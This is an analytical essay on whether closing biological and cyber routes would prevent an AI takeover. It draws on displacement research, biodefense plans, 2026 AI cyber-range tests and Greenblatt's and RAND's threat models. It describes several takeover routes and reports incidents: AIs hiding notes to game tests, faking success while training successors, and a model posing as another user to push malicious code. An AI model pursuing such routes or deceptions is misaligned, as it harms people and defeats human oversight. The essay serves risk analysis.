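The overall figures are less reassuring about AI takeover than they look. Almost half the checks tested only whether crime had moved to another place, and this was the only type of check in which benefits spread more often than crime was displaced. An AI that switched from pathogens to hacking would be changing its method rather than its location. In the remaining checks, displacement appears in 28 percent of cases and a spread of benefits in 17 percent.

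The percentages also don't measure how much crime moved. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the original studies had designs too weak for a confident answer. Guerette and Bowers could compare the sizes of the effects in only 13 studies. In those, when crime moved to nearby places, the increase there was on average smaller than the reduction from the measure. Later meta-analyses, some by the same researchers, pooled effect sizes instead of counting findings. They too found that benefits were at least as likely to spread to nearby areas as crime was to move there, but they also mainly studied movement between places.

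Researchers can also miss displacement altogether. An offender might move to a distant city, or take up internet fraud that nobody connects to the burglaries that stopped. Most evaluations cover a short period and places close to the protected area. Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield (2004) tracked changes in method after a scheme blocked access to the backs of houses. After a delay, burglars began to enter more often through the front, but burglary in the area still fell substantially.

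Some measures against financial crime also seem to have caused little switching. New identification procedures greatly reduced check fraud in Sweden, and the police guide reports no sign of a rise in various other crimes the fraudsters might have taken up. When banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime there fell without an apparent increase in bank or other robberies.

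Payment cards are the usual counterexample. A chip card produces a new code for each purchase, so a thief who copies the card's data can't easily make a counterfeit that works in a shop with a chip reader. But a website or telephone seller can't read the chip, and may accept the card number with a few other details. As chip cards spread, in Britain in the 2000s and in the United States about a decade later, counterfeit fraud in shops declined and fraud in remote purchases grew. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the chip can't account for the whole increase. But fraudsters had an obvious reason to switch, because they could still use the card numbers they had already stolen to buy goods online.

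### What makes an attacker switch

According to the police guide, displacement depends on the offender's motivation, the offender's familiarity with other crimes and places, and the opportunities nearby. The examples suggest that an AI attempting a takeover is more likely to switch routes if its goal is fixed, its skills transfer, it knows the alternatives, and they are not much harder than the closed route.

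Offenders with a fixed goal keep looking for ways to reach it. People who steal to pay for an addiction tend to move to other crimes that will pay for it, and career criminals are more likely to switch than to stop. Opportunists often stop. After police cracked down on street prostitution in one part of London, many of the women gave it up, since they had done it mainly as an easy way to earn money. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a 1984 book, only 43 percent said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary.

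What a determined offender can do instead then depends on their skills and knowledge. A group that can plan a hijacking has already learned to handle weapons, control hostages and bargain with a government, and these skills are also useful in a kidnapping. A burglar's skills are less useful for forging checks. Offenders also tend to stay near places they know, because elsewhere they can't judge the risks or find the exits. Even highly motivated offenders need time to scout new territory or learn a new technique, and they commit fewer crimes in the meantime.

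The extra difficulty of another route matters because most offenders have other things to do. A casual shoplifter whose local supermarket installs better security is unlikely to cross the city to steal the odd item. Honest work may also become more attractive once the easy crime is gone. In the formal model, the shoplifter corresponds to an attacker whose next-best route is worth less than its best cooperative option.

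Much of the displacement research concerns people with modest aims and limited skills, which helps explain why switching is often incomplete. The 26 percent figure is a poor estimate of the chance that any particular attacker will switch, because it mixes people who would have stopped anyway with a smaller number who would not.

### How far the evidence applies to an AI

A misaligned AI that wanted control of the world would probably have unusually strong forms of the traits that predict switching. A single system can have a working knowledge of biology, software, finance and persuasion, so it would need less time than a burglar to learn a new method. It could also compare its options before acting, whereas many offenders take an opportunity they come across. In incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, AI agents found other ways to reach a goal when a restriction blocked them.

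These similarities make terrorists a better guide than shoplifters, but a terrorist movement can lose a team and send another the next year. After the Irish Republican Army narrowly missed killing Margaret Thatcher with a bomb in Brighton in 1984, it wrote that "we have only to be lucky once". An AI that humans can still shut down might get only one attempt, so it might refuse a second-best route that a terrorist group would try.

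Human attackers also learn from one another's attempts. Dugan and colleagues describe a study by Holden of American hijackings from 1968 to 1972. Each successful hijacking for extortion led to two further attempts on average, with a median delay of 44 days. No one has taken over the world with an AI's abilities, so an AI would have no successful example to copy. It would have to judge an untested plan from theory, simulations and whatever it could practice unnoticed. A very capable AI might do this well, but a system near human level could easily be wrong about a route it had never used, and it might be aware of that risk.

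The terrorism studies also count attacks, which are only a means to what terrorists want. A group that kidnaps an ambassador instead of hijacking a plane can still frighten a government and attract publicity, and many other crimes would do the same. Far fewer methods could give an AI irreversible control, so the increase in hostage-takings is weak evidence about whether an AI could replace a pathogen with something equally effective.

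Enders and Sandler favor policies that deprive terrorists of money, weapons and recruits, since a group short of these is less able to mount any kind of attack. This lesson may apply to AI better than the terrorism figures do. For an AI, the corresponding resources might be computing power, money and human helpers. The argument rests more on economic reasoning than on measured results, and it applies only to resources that the attacker can't easily replace.

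## How far can biodefense and cybersecurity close their routes?

Physical barriers could probably stop most airborne pathogens from spreading, including engineered ones, but there is little sign that any country had stocked enough of them by late 2026. Cybersecurity is harder to judge. Developers can, in principle, find the flaws in their own software before an attacker does, but two AI models tested that year broke into a well-defended simulated network in every run they completed. Cybersecurity may still do more than biodefense to prevent a takeover, because an AI could use hacking to prepare almost any route, while a pathogen would be useful mainly in the last stage.

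### A plan built on barriers

Andrew Snyder-Beattie runs the biosecurity program at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he described a four-part plan for surviving the worst biological attacks. People need protective equipment, mainly respirators, and buildings with clean air where they can take the respirators off to eat and sleep. Detection systems have to pick up a new pathogen before it has infected most of the population. These three measures are meant to give time for the fourth, medical countermeasures such as vaccines, antibiotics and antivirals, to end the emergency.

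Medicines come last because they are slow to develop and usually work against one disease. COVID vaccines took almost a year. Vaccine developers hope to cut that to 100 days, but the Omicron variant infected about 80 percent of China's population in six weeks. An attacker can also design a pathogen to defeat a particular medicine. Soviet weapons scientists produced plague that resisted 16 kinds of antibiotics. Australian researchers who altered a mousepox virus to sterilize mice accidentally made one that killed even vaccinated mice.

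Barriers are much harder to design around. A filter traps particles whatever genes they carry, and heat, ultraviolet light and drying damage nearly all microbes, which are too small to carry armor. Snyder-Beattie illustrates the point with a person in a box. If an attacker and a defender can each release any substance into the box, the attacker probably wins. But real populations are more like ten people in ten connected boxes, where the attacker can infect only the first person and the defender can block the connections.

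The substitution objection also applies within biology, where barriers have a clear advantage over vaccines. If a country vaccinates everyone against smallpox, an attacker has a reason to pick another virus. But a respirator that keeps out smallpox also keeps out the other virus, so the attacker has to give up on airborne infection or find people who aren't wearing respirators.

The respirator that Snyder-Beattie favors is a reusable rubbery mask that filters out about 99 percent of particles. Unlike some models, it has no valve that lets breath out unfiltered, so it cleans the air in both directions. If an infected person and a healthy person both wear one, a hundredth of the particles get out and a hundredth of those get in, a 10,000-fold reduction. He thinks that would stop even measles. The filters last six months of constant use, the mask keeps for about 20 years in storage, and it fits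 around 90 percent of faces without training. It also makes talking difficult and collects condensation, and a beard can break the seal. Snyder-Beattie admits he has never worn his for a full working week.

The 10,000-fold figure applies only while both people are wearing their masks. Suppose a person's risk depends on the total number of particles they inhale, and a tenth of their exposure comes during meals and sleep. Even a perfect mask would then cut the risk only tenfold, unless the person had somewhere safe to eat and sleep without it.

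For that, the plan relies on materials that are already common. One is glycol, a chemical used in theater fog machines, which kills airborne microbes even when the vapor is too thin to see. Tests in military barracks in the 1940s found reductions of around 10,000-fold, but Snyder-Beattie expects only about 30-fold in a normal building, where fresh air keeps carrying the vapor away. Fans could also push outside air through a filter, keeping indoor pressure slightly high so that air leaks out through the cracks instead of in. Laboratories use similar equipment to keep mice without immune systems alive. About 60 percent of American houses have a strong enough furnace fan, and his team thinks people could improvise filters from household insulation. Nobody has tested most of this at scale. Snyder-Beattie sees ultraviolet lamps as a longer-term measure, because he doubts manufacturers could put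 them everywhere within two years.

Detection looks like the weakest part. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Open Philanthropy funds, sequences genetic material in wastewater from more than 20 American sewage systems, so it can detect a virus no one was looking for. At the time of the interview, Snyder-Beattie expected it to detect a new virus by the time 1 percent of a population had caught it, which he called "not very good". If infections doubled every three days, 1 percent would become 64 percent in 18 days. Detecting the virus at 0.1 percent would give about ten more days' warning but take roughly ten times as much sequencing.

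Sequencing helps most against a pathogen that spreads without symptoms, like the ones in AI 2027. Doctors would probably notice a disease that made people ill quickly, so sequencing would add little. HIV circulated for decades before anyone identified it. Against an equally slow infection, a warning when 1 percent of people were infected could save most of the population.

### A cheap attack and an unstoppable one

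Biology has a reputation for favoring attackers, and it does favor them on cost. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States bought more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine for well over $1 billion. A researcher later synthesized horsepox, a related virus, for about $100,000. By that comparison, the defense cost 10,000 times as much as the attack. Snyder-Beattie says a real attacker might have to spend ten times more, which would still leave a ratio of 1,000 to 1. He struggles to think of another area of national security so lopsided.

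But a cheap attack can still fail. Snyder-Beattie separates cost from whether a defender who is willing to pay can protect most people. Before missile defense, almost nothing could stop a nuclear warhead, however much a country spent. He thinks pathogens are different because walls and filters can block them, and a rich society can afford both.

Respirators don't improve the cost ratio. Snyder-Beattie hopes to bring the price down from about $50 to $10. At $10, one for every American would cost roughly $3.4 billion, or 34,000 times the price of the horsepox experiment. But if an attacker failed with one virus and spent another $100,000 on a second, the defender would need a new vaccine but could keep the same respirators. Spread over 20 years, the respirators would cost about $170 million a year, compared with the roughly $10 billion a year that the United States spends on missile defense.

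The cost ratio matters more for human attackers than for a misaligned AI. Many small groups can afford an attack that costs $100,000, but few can afford one that costs $100 million. That difference would matter little to an AI with a large fortune or its own factories. Such an AI would care more about whether the attack worked, and on that question biology looks better for the defender.

### Would these defenses stop measles?

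In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin claims that defenses like these would stop even measles. He estimates that better indoor air would cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, instant testing would cut it threefold by prompting infected people to quarantine, and a modest boost to the immune system in the nose and lungs would cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these make an 18-fold reduction, which Buterin gives as "perhaps 10-20x", if not more.

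Epidemiologists measure contagiousness by the number of people whom one case infects, on average, when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks if defenses push that number below 1. For measles, the usual estimate is 12 to 18, so the claim is easy to check:

| Cut in transmission | New cases per case, if measles starts at 12 | New cases per case, if measles starts at 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 1.8 |
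| 18-fold | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 20-fold | 0.6 | 0.9 |

At the bottom of Buterin's range, measles keeps spreading. With an 18-fold cut in transmission, it dies out on the lower estimate of how contagious it is and holds steady on the higher one, so his claim about measles is true only near the top of his range. But most diseases are much less contagious. Each person with the original strain of COVID infected around 3 others at first, so even a 10-fold cut would have ended it quickly.

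The multiplication also assumes that each defense works everywhere. Suppose only 80 percent of transmission happens in buildings with treated air. A fourfold cut reduces that share to 20 percent of the original total, but the 20 percent that happens elsewhere is unaffected, so overall transmission falls 2.5-fold instead of fourfold. The full set of defenses then cuts transmission about 11-fold, which is too little to stop measles. If an attacker designed a pathogen that the tests missed, the threefold reduction from quarantine would disappear, and the remaining defenses would cut transmission 6-fold even with treated air everywhere. That would still be enough to stop the original COVID, but not anything nearly as contagious as measles.

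Buterin's calculation leaves out respirators. If people wore good ones for half of their exposure, they would roughly halve the remaining transmission, raising the 11-fold cut to about 22-fold. So the two plans together could plausibly stop a disease as contagious as measles even with patchy installation, provided people kept wearing their respirators.

Pushing the reproduction number below 1 doesn't protect the people whom an attacker infects directly. If each case causes 0.8 more on average, every direct infection leads to about five cases in total before the chain dies out. An attacker could still kill a great many people by releasing a pathogen in thousands of places, but it would have to infect a large share of its victims directly instead of relying on the disease to spread.

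Kokotajlo, who accepts that countermeasures could foil a single strike, doubts that anyone trustworthy would be in a position to prepare them in time.

### Where the barriers fall short

Mirror bacteria are the hardest biological threat to defend against, and Buterin's defenses don't cover them. Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, and the molecules of mirror bacteria would be mirror images of the usual ones. Most animals, and perhaps many plants, might be unable to fight them off. The bacteria could then live in soil and on trees and blow in through a window, so stopping transmission between people would not be enough.

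Snyder-Beattie's plan goes somewhat further than Buterin's. He told 80,000 Hours that there is a decent chance a 99 percent filter would keep people alive, although a heavily contaminated area would need more filtration. Medicine would help little at first, since all the antibiotics the United States produces, including those for farm animals, would cover only about a tenth of its people. A researcher on his team calculated that if the crops died too, the country could feed itself on bacteria grown on natural gas. Firms already sell such bacteria as fish food, but the factories needed would cost about $500 billion. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic between 10 and 80 percent.

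For now, the main protection against mirror bacteria is that nobody can make them. Some scientists estimate that making them would take about $500 million and exceptional skill, which rules out most terrorists, and nearly all the researchers who once wanted to try have decided against it. Neither obstacle would stop a superintelligence with its own laboratories.

A second weakness is that Snyder-Beattie assumes someone stops the attacker after the first attack. That seems reasonable for a terrorist group that the whole world is hunting, or a small state at war with larger ones. The assumption is less safe for an AI that has hidden copies of itself on many servers and can release a new pathogen each month. Respirators would still work against later pathogens, but people would have to depend on filtered air for as long as the attacks continued.

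Snyder-Beattie says that an AI might combine pathogens with cyberattacks or drones, which would make his biodefense plan much harder to carry out. More people would also have to leave home to repair networks or shut down data centers, and a stockpile sized for nurses and power-station staff might not cover them. He expects respirators to remain useful if the attack followed a nuclear war, but he does not claim that the rest of the plan would still work.

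### Few respirators in the stockpile

The United States has about 50 million essential workers, and its national stockpile held 540 million disposable masks in 2022, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. At one mask per worker per day, the masks would have run out in less than 11 days.

Reusable respirators would last far longer, but most published work on them is still advocacy for government purchases. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) recommended a first federal purchase of 200,000 for about $10 million, enough for one essential worker in 250. The Center for Health Security (2025) was still urging the government to move away from single-use masks, noting that one reusable respirator can replace hundreds. Snyder-Beattie knew of only one large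 order, from the US Department of Defense. BlueDot's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* sets out a two-to-three-year campaign to get a single government to build a proper stockpile.

The US government still funds medical countermeasures based on a list of threats. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, explains in *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026) that federal agencies judge which dangers pose the greatest risk to national security and develop drugs and vaccines for those. In June 2026, ASPR ordered another $52.7 million of smallpox vaccine and related supplies, according to the manufacturer, Emergent BioSolutions (2026). The same money would have bought about a million reusable respirators at $50 each.

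Smallpox is a credible threat, and the agencies also consider how new diseases might emerge, so the purchase isn't foolish. But it does little against an attacker who can read the list and choose something that isn't on it. For an AI deciding at the end of 2026, the biological route would have been about as open as it was before COVID, apart from faster vaccines.

### Why software might favor the defender

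Buterin rejects the view, held by many security professionals, that cyber defense is a losing battle in which the best anyone can do is repair flaws as attackers discover them. He accepts that an AI that is very good at finding flaws would be dangerous if only attackers had it. But if everyone had it, software developers could run it on their own code before release, leaving attackers no flaws to find. Developers can search first, and a program, unlike a city, can in principle be free of weaknesses.

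The search would have to be extremely thorough. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws and the developer's AI has a 99 percent chance of catching each one. The chance that it catches them all is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 percent. With only 10 flaws, the chance rises to 90 percent. This is why Buterin emphasizes keeping critical programs small and isolating them from everything else. An attacker who uses the same AI as the developer will probably find few of the remaining flaws, because they are the kind that AI tends to miss. An attacker with a better AI may find many, so the argument works only if defenders have tools about as good as the attacker's.

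Another method, formal verification, avoids the search. A developer writes a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and a computer checks the proof. Few projects use it because writing the proofs has always taken so much expert labor. In May 2026, Buterin argued that AI would change this and make verification one of the most important tools in security (Inabinet, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*).

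Buterin's own evidence for an improving trend is thin. It is mainly a chart of falling error rates in code, which assumes the best available security techniques and comes from a survey that an AI research tool compiled for him. His stronger argument challenges AI 2027. He writes that if a hundred million superintelligent AIs thinking at thousands of times human speed can't produce software without such flaws, then superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario supposes.

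Buterin expects some flaws to survive. A proof shows that a program matches its specification, but people often specify the wrong thing. Companies will also keep writing careless code for products where a failure hardly matters. He thinks the systems that keep people alive will avoid both problems, because their owners will have simple requirements and strong reasons to be careful.

That may be true of a new water plant in 2035. Existing plants run on decades-old equipment, some of it from manufacturers that no longer exist, and checking code before release comes too late for code already in use. Even when a fix is available, an owner may wait weeks to install it for fear of stopping the machinery. Hardware can also have flaws, which is why Buterin wants chips that buyers can inspect and production lines with checks at every stage. Even perfect software gives access to anyone with the right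 password, including an employee whom an AI has deceived or bribed. In time, replacing equipment and improving habits could deal with most of these problems, but a misaligned AI might act before then.

### AI attacks on test networks in 2026

The clearest measurements of what AI can do to a network come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI builds simulated company networks and asks models to take control of them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a much harder simulation.

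Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has strong security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. The models were told only to gain administrator control of the research systems. The two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in September, the highest level in its safety framework.

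The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. One run took little more than five hours. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building the network, and the models beat it the first time anyone used it. They did original security research during the attacks, which AISI had not seen a model do in earlier tests.

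Several features of the test made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network had automatic protection but no human or AI defender watching it, and one important Windows defense was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. However, AISI describes the results as a lower bound on what the models can do, since a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results.

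The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the UK government on computer security, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) alongside the results. Peter Haigh, its deputy technology chief, warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported.

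By then, the Canadian government, the European Commission and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had recently suffered AI-assisted attacks. Millions of people still could not reach many of the department's online benefits services on the fifth day, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The British government had not said who was responsible. Nothing published suggests that an AI acted on its own initiative in these cases, so they show what human attackers can do with AI help and how long a large institution can take to recover.

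Defenders have also been using the new models. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that these models abruptly increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000 percent. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who led the work, treat this increase as a danger and call for faster repairs and tools that favor defenders. The increase is also consistent with Buterin's argument, because developers have to find a flaw before they can remove it. Whether the discoveries make anyone safer depends on how quickly repairs reach the affected machines.

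Defenders currently look worst on speed. Haigh advises organizations to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old systems that they can't repair or monitor. If an organization takes three days to install a repair, GPT-6.2 Astra has time for four median runs against a network like Zero Energy, for under $700 in total. Haigh admits that none of his advice is new. He says the necessary tools already exist and organizations must start using them more urgently.

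The AISI tests are therefore strong evidence against the security of ordinary networks in 2026, but much weaker evidence against Buterin's long-run prediction. He assumes that both sides have the best AI and that the defender has had time to prepare, whereas in Zero Energy only the attacker had a frontier model. A fairer test would let an equally capable model inspect and repair the network beforehand and monitor it during the attack. Until someone publishes the results of such a test, his claim that defense eventually wins remains a plausible forecast.

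### Hacking as a step toward other weapons

An AI that wants control could use a pathogen only to kill or threaten people, but it could use hacking for many different plans. By hacking, it could steal money, take over computers to run more copies of itself, delete records that would reveal what it was doing, or shut down the systems meant to stop it.

Hacking could weaken some parts of biodefense far more than others, because they depend on computers to very different degrees. Respirators and glycol-soaked towels have no software to attack. Sequencing laboratories send their findings over networks, so an intruder could hide an unfamiliar virus by deleting it from the results, without tampering with any samples. Vaccine production is also vulnerable. Some COVID vaccines needed more than 200 components from many countries, and an attack on one supplier's computers could delay production. An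 AI that combined hacking with a pathogen would therefore probably target detection and vaccine production rather than respirators.

Buterin would like each country or city to run its own physical security, using locally developed or open-source technology, so that one flaw doesn't make them all vulnerable.

Imperfect cyber defenses can still help when a plan requires several break-ins. Suppose a biological attack requires an AI to break into a laboratory, a shipping company and a disease-monitoring network. If each break-in has a 90 percent chance of success, all three succeed about 73 percent of the time. If better security cut each chance to 60 percent, all three would succeed only about 22 percent of the time. The real drop might be smaller, because an AI could use one flaw in shared software to get into all three.

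Security helps much less when the AI can choose its victim. An AI that needs access to a particular laboratory has to get past that laboratory's defenses, but an AI that needs money can steal it from anyone. If it tried 100 companies and had only a 5 percent chance with each, it would have a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. It could steal ordinary computing power the same way, since a great deal of it is poorly guarded. Generally improving security would make these thefts slower and more likely to be noticed, but probably wouldn't prevent them.

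This suggests first protecting the systems that have no substitute, including the computers that hold the most advanced AI models, the networks that control weapons and power supplies, and the laboratories and warning systems that biodefense depends on. There are few enough of these systems that their owners could rewrite the critical software, replace the old equipment and employ people to monitor them. But secure software would not stop an AI from persuading people to give it power or from earning money honestly.

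## Which routes would remain, and how much harder are they?

If the biological and cyber routes were closed, most of the remaining ways for an AI to take over would be slower or need many more people to cooperate. But companies and governments that trusted an AI might willingly give it robots, factories and weapons, and neither air filters nor secure software would prevent that.

The table compares six remaining routes with the biological one. Nobody has measured any of its entries, which are rough judgments about an AI somewhat more capable than the best human experts.

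| Route | What the AI would need | How long it might take | How visible it would be | Humans who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens (for comparison) | Laboratory work, and robots or loyal people to keep its computers running afterward | Months for the attack, perhaps years to prepare for the aftermath | Low until release | Few |
| Control of robots, weapons and industry that humans hand over | Lasting trust, and enough robots to win a fight | Years | The build-up is public, but the danger isn't obvious | Millions, nearly all unaware |
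| Political influence and persuasion | Access to leaders and a record of good advice | Months to years | The influence shows, but the motive doesn't | Dozens to thousands of officials |
| Alliance with a human faction | A group with authority or weapons that wants more power | Months to years | Low at first, but any member could reveal it | A handful of leaders, perhaps many followers |
| Sabotage of the research that produces its successors | A trusted job inside an AI company | Months for each new model | Very low if people can't follow the research | Almost none |
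| Nuclear escalation | Influence over leaders, warning data or launch systems | Unknown to prepare, hours to carry out | Total once it starts | Few, probably deceived |
| Technology not yet invented | Research far beyond human ability, plus laboratories and materials | Unknown | Unknown | Few if it has robots, otherwise laboratory staff |

Sabotaging research or starting a nuclear war would probably not give an AI control on its own. Sabotage would keep misaligned AIs deployed, but they would still need a way to overpower or outmaneuver people. A nuclear war would wreck much of the industry an AI depends on, so an AI with access to launch systems might gain more by threatening a launch than by carrying one out.

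### Greenblatt's ranking

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, went through possible routes to an AI takeover in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He spoke from memory, without his written list of takeover plans. He said which routes he found more believable but gave no probabilities.

He thought the most plausible story was perhaps that humans give the AIs everything they need. In this story, the AIs sabotage the experiments that would reveal their aims but otherwise behave well. They cure diseases and build up industry, and most people conclude that AI has turned out fine. The AIs act openly only if humans get in their way, which might not happen until AIs run all the armies, or might never happen. If it never does, life on Earth could stay pleasant while the AIs do as they like with the rest of space.

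Greenblatt also found it pretty plausible that a very superhuman AI would invent technology, such as nanotechnology, that gave it overwhelming military power. Even if a developer forbade the work, the AI could do it on unmonitored computing power and have laboratory staff run experiments whose purpose they didn't understand.

A "sudden robot coup" would take less ability. In this scenario, the United States and China each build a vast robot army to compete with the other, and then the robots seize power. An AI might also escape, build an industrial base and kill almost everyone with bioweapons. He thinks AIs of roughly human intelligence could in principle do this if they were fast and very well coordinated. He is least sure about superhuman persuasion, which means making people act wildly against their own interests very quickly. It may not be possible, but if it is, he expects it to make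 takeover much easier.

If a voluntary handover is more plausible than a bioweapon attack, closing the biological route might not change the AI's plans. In the model, closing a route that the AI was not going to use does not change the chance of takeover. However, a handover is plausible partly because people might allow it, and an AI can't count on that. An AI that expected its developer to replace it soon might not have time to wait for a handover, and would then care more about a faster route.

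### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer and his two colleagues started from that hypothesis because they thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. As Vermeer recounts in Scientific American, they tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to cause extinction. They examined only whether an AI could succeed and left aside whether it would want to try.

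The study found nuclear war to be the weakest method. Even if an AI aimed the warheads at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, lists three ways an AI could start such a war. A government might give the AI a role in launch decisions, the AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false warning data, or it might break into poorly protected launch systems. Good cybersecurity would help against a break-in and some kinds of false data, but it wouldn't stop a government from giving the AI a role in launch decisions.

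Vermeer's article is more confident about pathogens than the study is. He writes that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone. The study, as The Sociable quotes it, could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk or rule it out.

The study calls deliberate global warming "a true extinction threat" but finds it unclear what an AI would contribute. The gas required would weigh less than the plastic people make each year, but that is still the output of a worldwide industry. An attacker who lost the biological route and had only this one would be much worse off.

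The study also considers attacks that combine routes. A pathogen might not need to kill more than 99 percent of people if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors had gathered. A biological route that defenders had only partly closed could therefore still help an AI that had other weapons.

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of the three methods: the goal of doing so, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without humans to maintain it.

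An AI that wanted only control would not have to aim at extinction, and it would not have to manage without people if they stayed alive to run the power stations. RAND's findings are therefore good evidence that killing everyone is hard, but weak evidence that taking control is hard.

### What pathogens would save the AI

The biological route is harder than it first appears because the AI would have to keep running without humans. According to the study, a pandemic that killed most people would almost certainly shut down the infrastructure that AI now depends on. Greenblatt also warned that an AI that killed its human workforce too early might "decay into ruin" without workers, so it would first need robots, or people who were loyal to it or whom it had enslaved. Merely threatening to release a pathogen would avoid this problem, but it would also reveal that the AI was hostile.

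An AI that could survive its own pandemic would already have part of what it needed for a robot coup. The pandemic would also leave fewer people to fight, so the AI would need fewer robots. Suppose, for illustration, that it needed 5 million robots with a pandemic and 20 million without one. AI 2027 has factories producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, closing the biological route would delay the AI by 15 months. At a tenth of that rate, the delay would be more than 12 years. So how much harder a robot coup would be without a pandemic depends heavily on how fast the world is building robots when the AI has to choose.

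### Robots and factories that humans hand over

Some robots will be in homes and warehouses long before any army depends on them. RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, and adds that existing security practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly. Another RAND publication describes a scenario in which an AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies.

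An AI can gain control of a fleet of robots by breaking into it or by already being in charge of it. Strong cybersecurity could prevent a break-in, but it would do little to stop an AI that the manufacturer had asked to write the robots' updates, because that AI would have authorized access to their software. If that AI took control, secure software would even make it harder for outsiders to take the robots back.

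Greenblatt explained why the usual answer, an off switch, is hard to make reliable. Humans must be able to trigger it from a distance without the AI being able to tamper with it. A switch that responds to a remote signal stops working if the AI can shield the robot from signals. The AI could also use cyberattacks to disrupt the human response, so it might win while its robots still looked weaker than the human army.

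In August 2026, Greenblatt described on the Dwarkesh Podcast how an AI takeover could happen without a long-standing plot. AI companies train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and some models learn to cheat for a better score. Developers penalize the cheating they catch, which can leave the kinds that people can't detect. In his scenario, teams of superhuman AIs eventually run much of the economy and the robot armies. One of them finds that seizing control is the surest way to get a high score, and the others decide it's a good time to join in. A warning from a loyal AI might come too late, or describe a conspiracy too complicated for anyone to confirm.

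Dwarkesh Patel, the host, doubted that people would let things get that far. He argued that AIs would cause smaller disasters well before a takeover, perhaps killing a thousand people to raise a company's quarterly profits, and that society would respond. Defenders would have this advantage against the slow routes but not against a sudden pathogen release. But Greenblatt expects companies to correct each problem as it appears, so incidents would become rarer while the worst ones became more serious. People might take the falling number of incidents as progress.

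### Keeping the same goals from one model to the next

AI companies replace their models frequently, and a new model may not share the goals of the one it replaces. If an AI needs several years to take control through trust, it has to pass its goals on to each successor or act before it is replaced.

Greenblatt described how AIs that write most of a company's code could run copies of themselves on its computers without its knowledge and tamper with the training of later models. He also described how an AI assigned to build a more capable model might find the task difficult, pretend to have succeeded, and give the next model goals that helped keep up the pretense.

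Suppose the handover takes ten model generations, and each time the AI has an 80 percent chance of passing on its goals unnoticed. The chance that all ten attempts succeed is only about 11 percent. If better checks cut the chance for each attempt to 60 percent, the overall chance would fall to 0.6 percent. The attempts would probably not be independent, because a successor with the same goals might be better at hiding them, and one that developed those goals on its own would need no tampering. Still, a slow route gives defenders repeated opportunities to catch the AI.

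An AI company might miss secret coordination among its own AIs. Patel recounted an incident that OpenAI had just disclosed. For about a month in 2026, AIs inside the company helped each other do well in tests by hiding notes in a system for distributing software. They seem to have tried again after the company shut the scheme down. They wanted better scores rather than power, and the system's eventual failure helped expose them. But a month is long enough to matter if an AI company is producing new models every few months.

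### Officials, voters and allies

Political influence could be enough for a takeover on its own, or an AI could use it to get robots. An AI could gain that influence without superhuman persuasion or any manipulation, because an adviser who is usually right can become hard to overrule.

Deceiving even one alert person can be hard. Greenblatt described, as he understood it, a security test at AISI in which Anthropic's Mythos tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. When the project's maintainer refused the code, the model opened a second account and posed as another user who urgently needed the change. The maintainer refused again. One failure by a 2026 model is weak evidence about a superintelligence, but it does show that persuasion is vulnerable as a route because the target can refuse or talk to other people.

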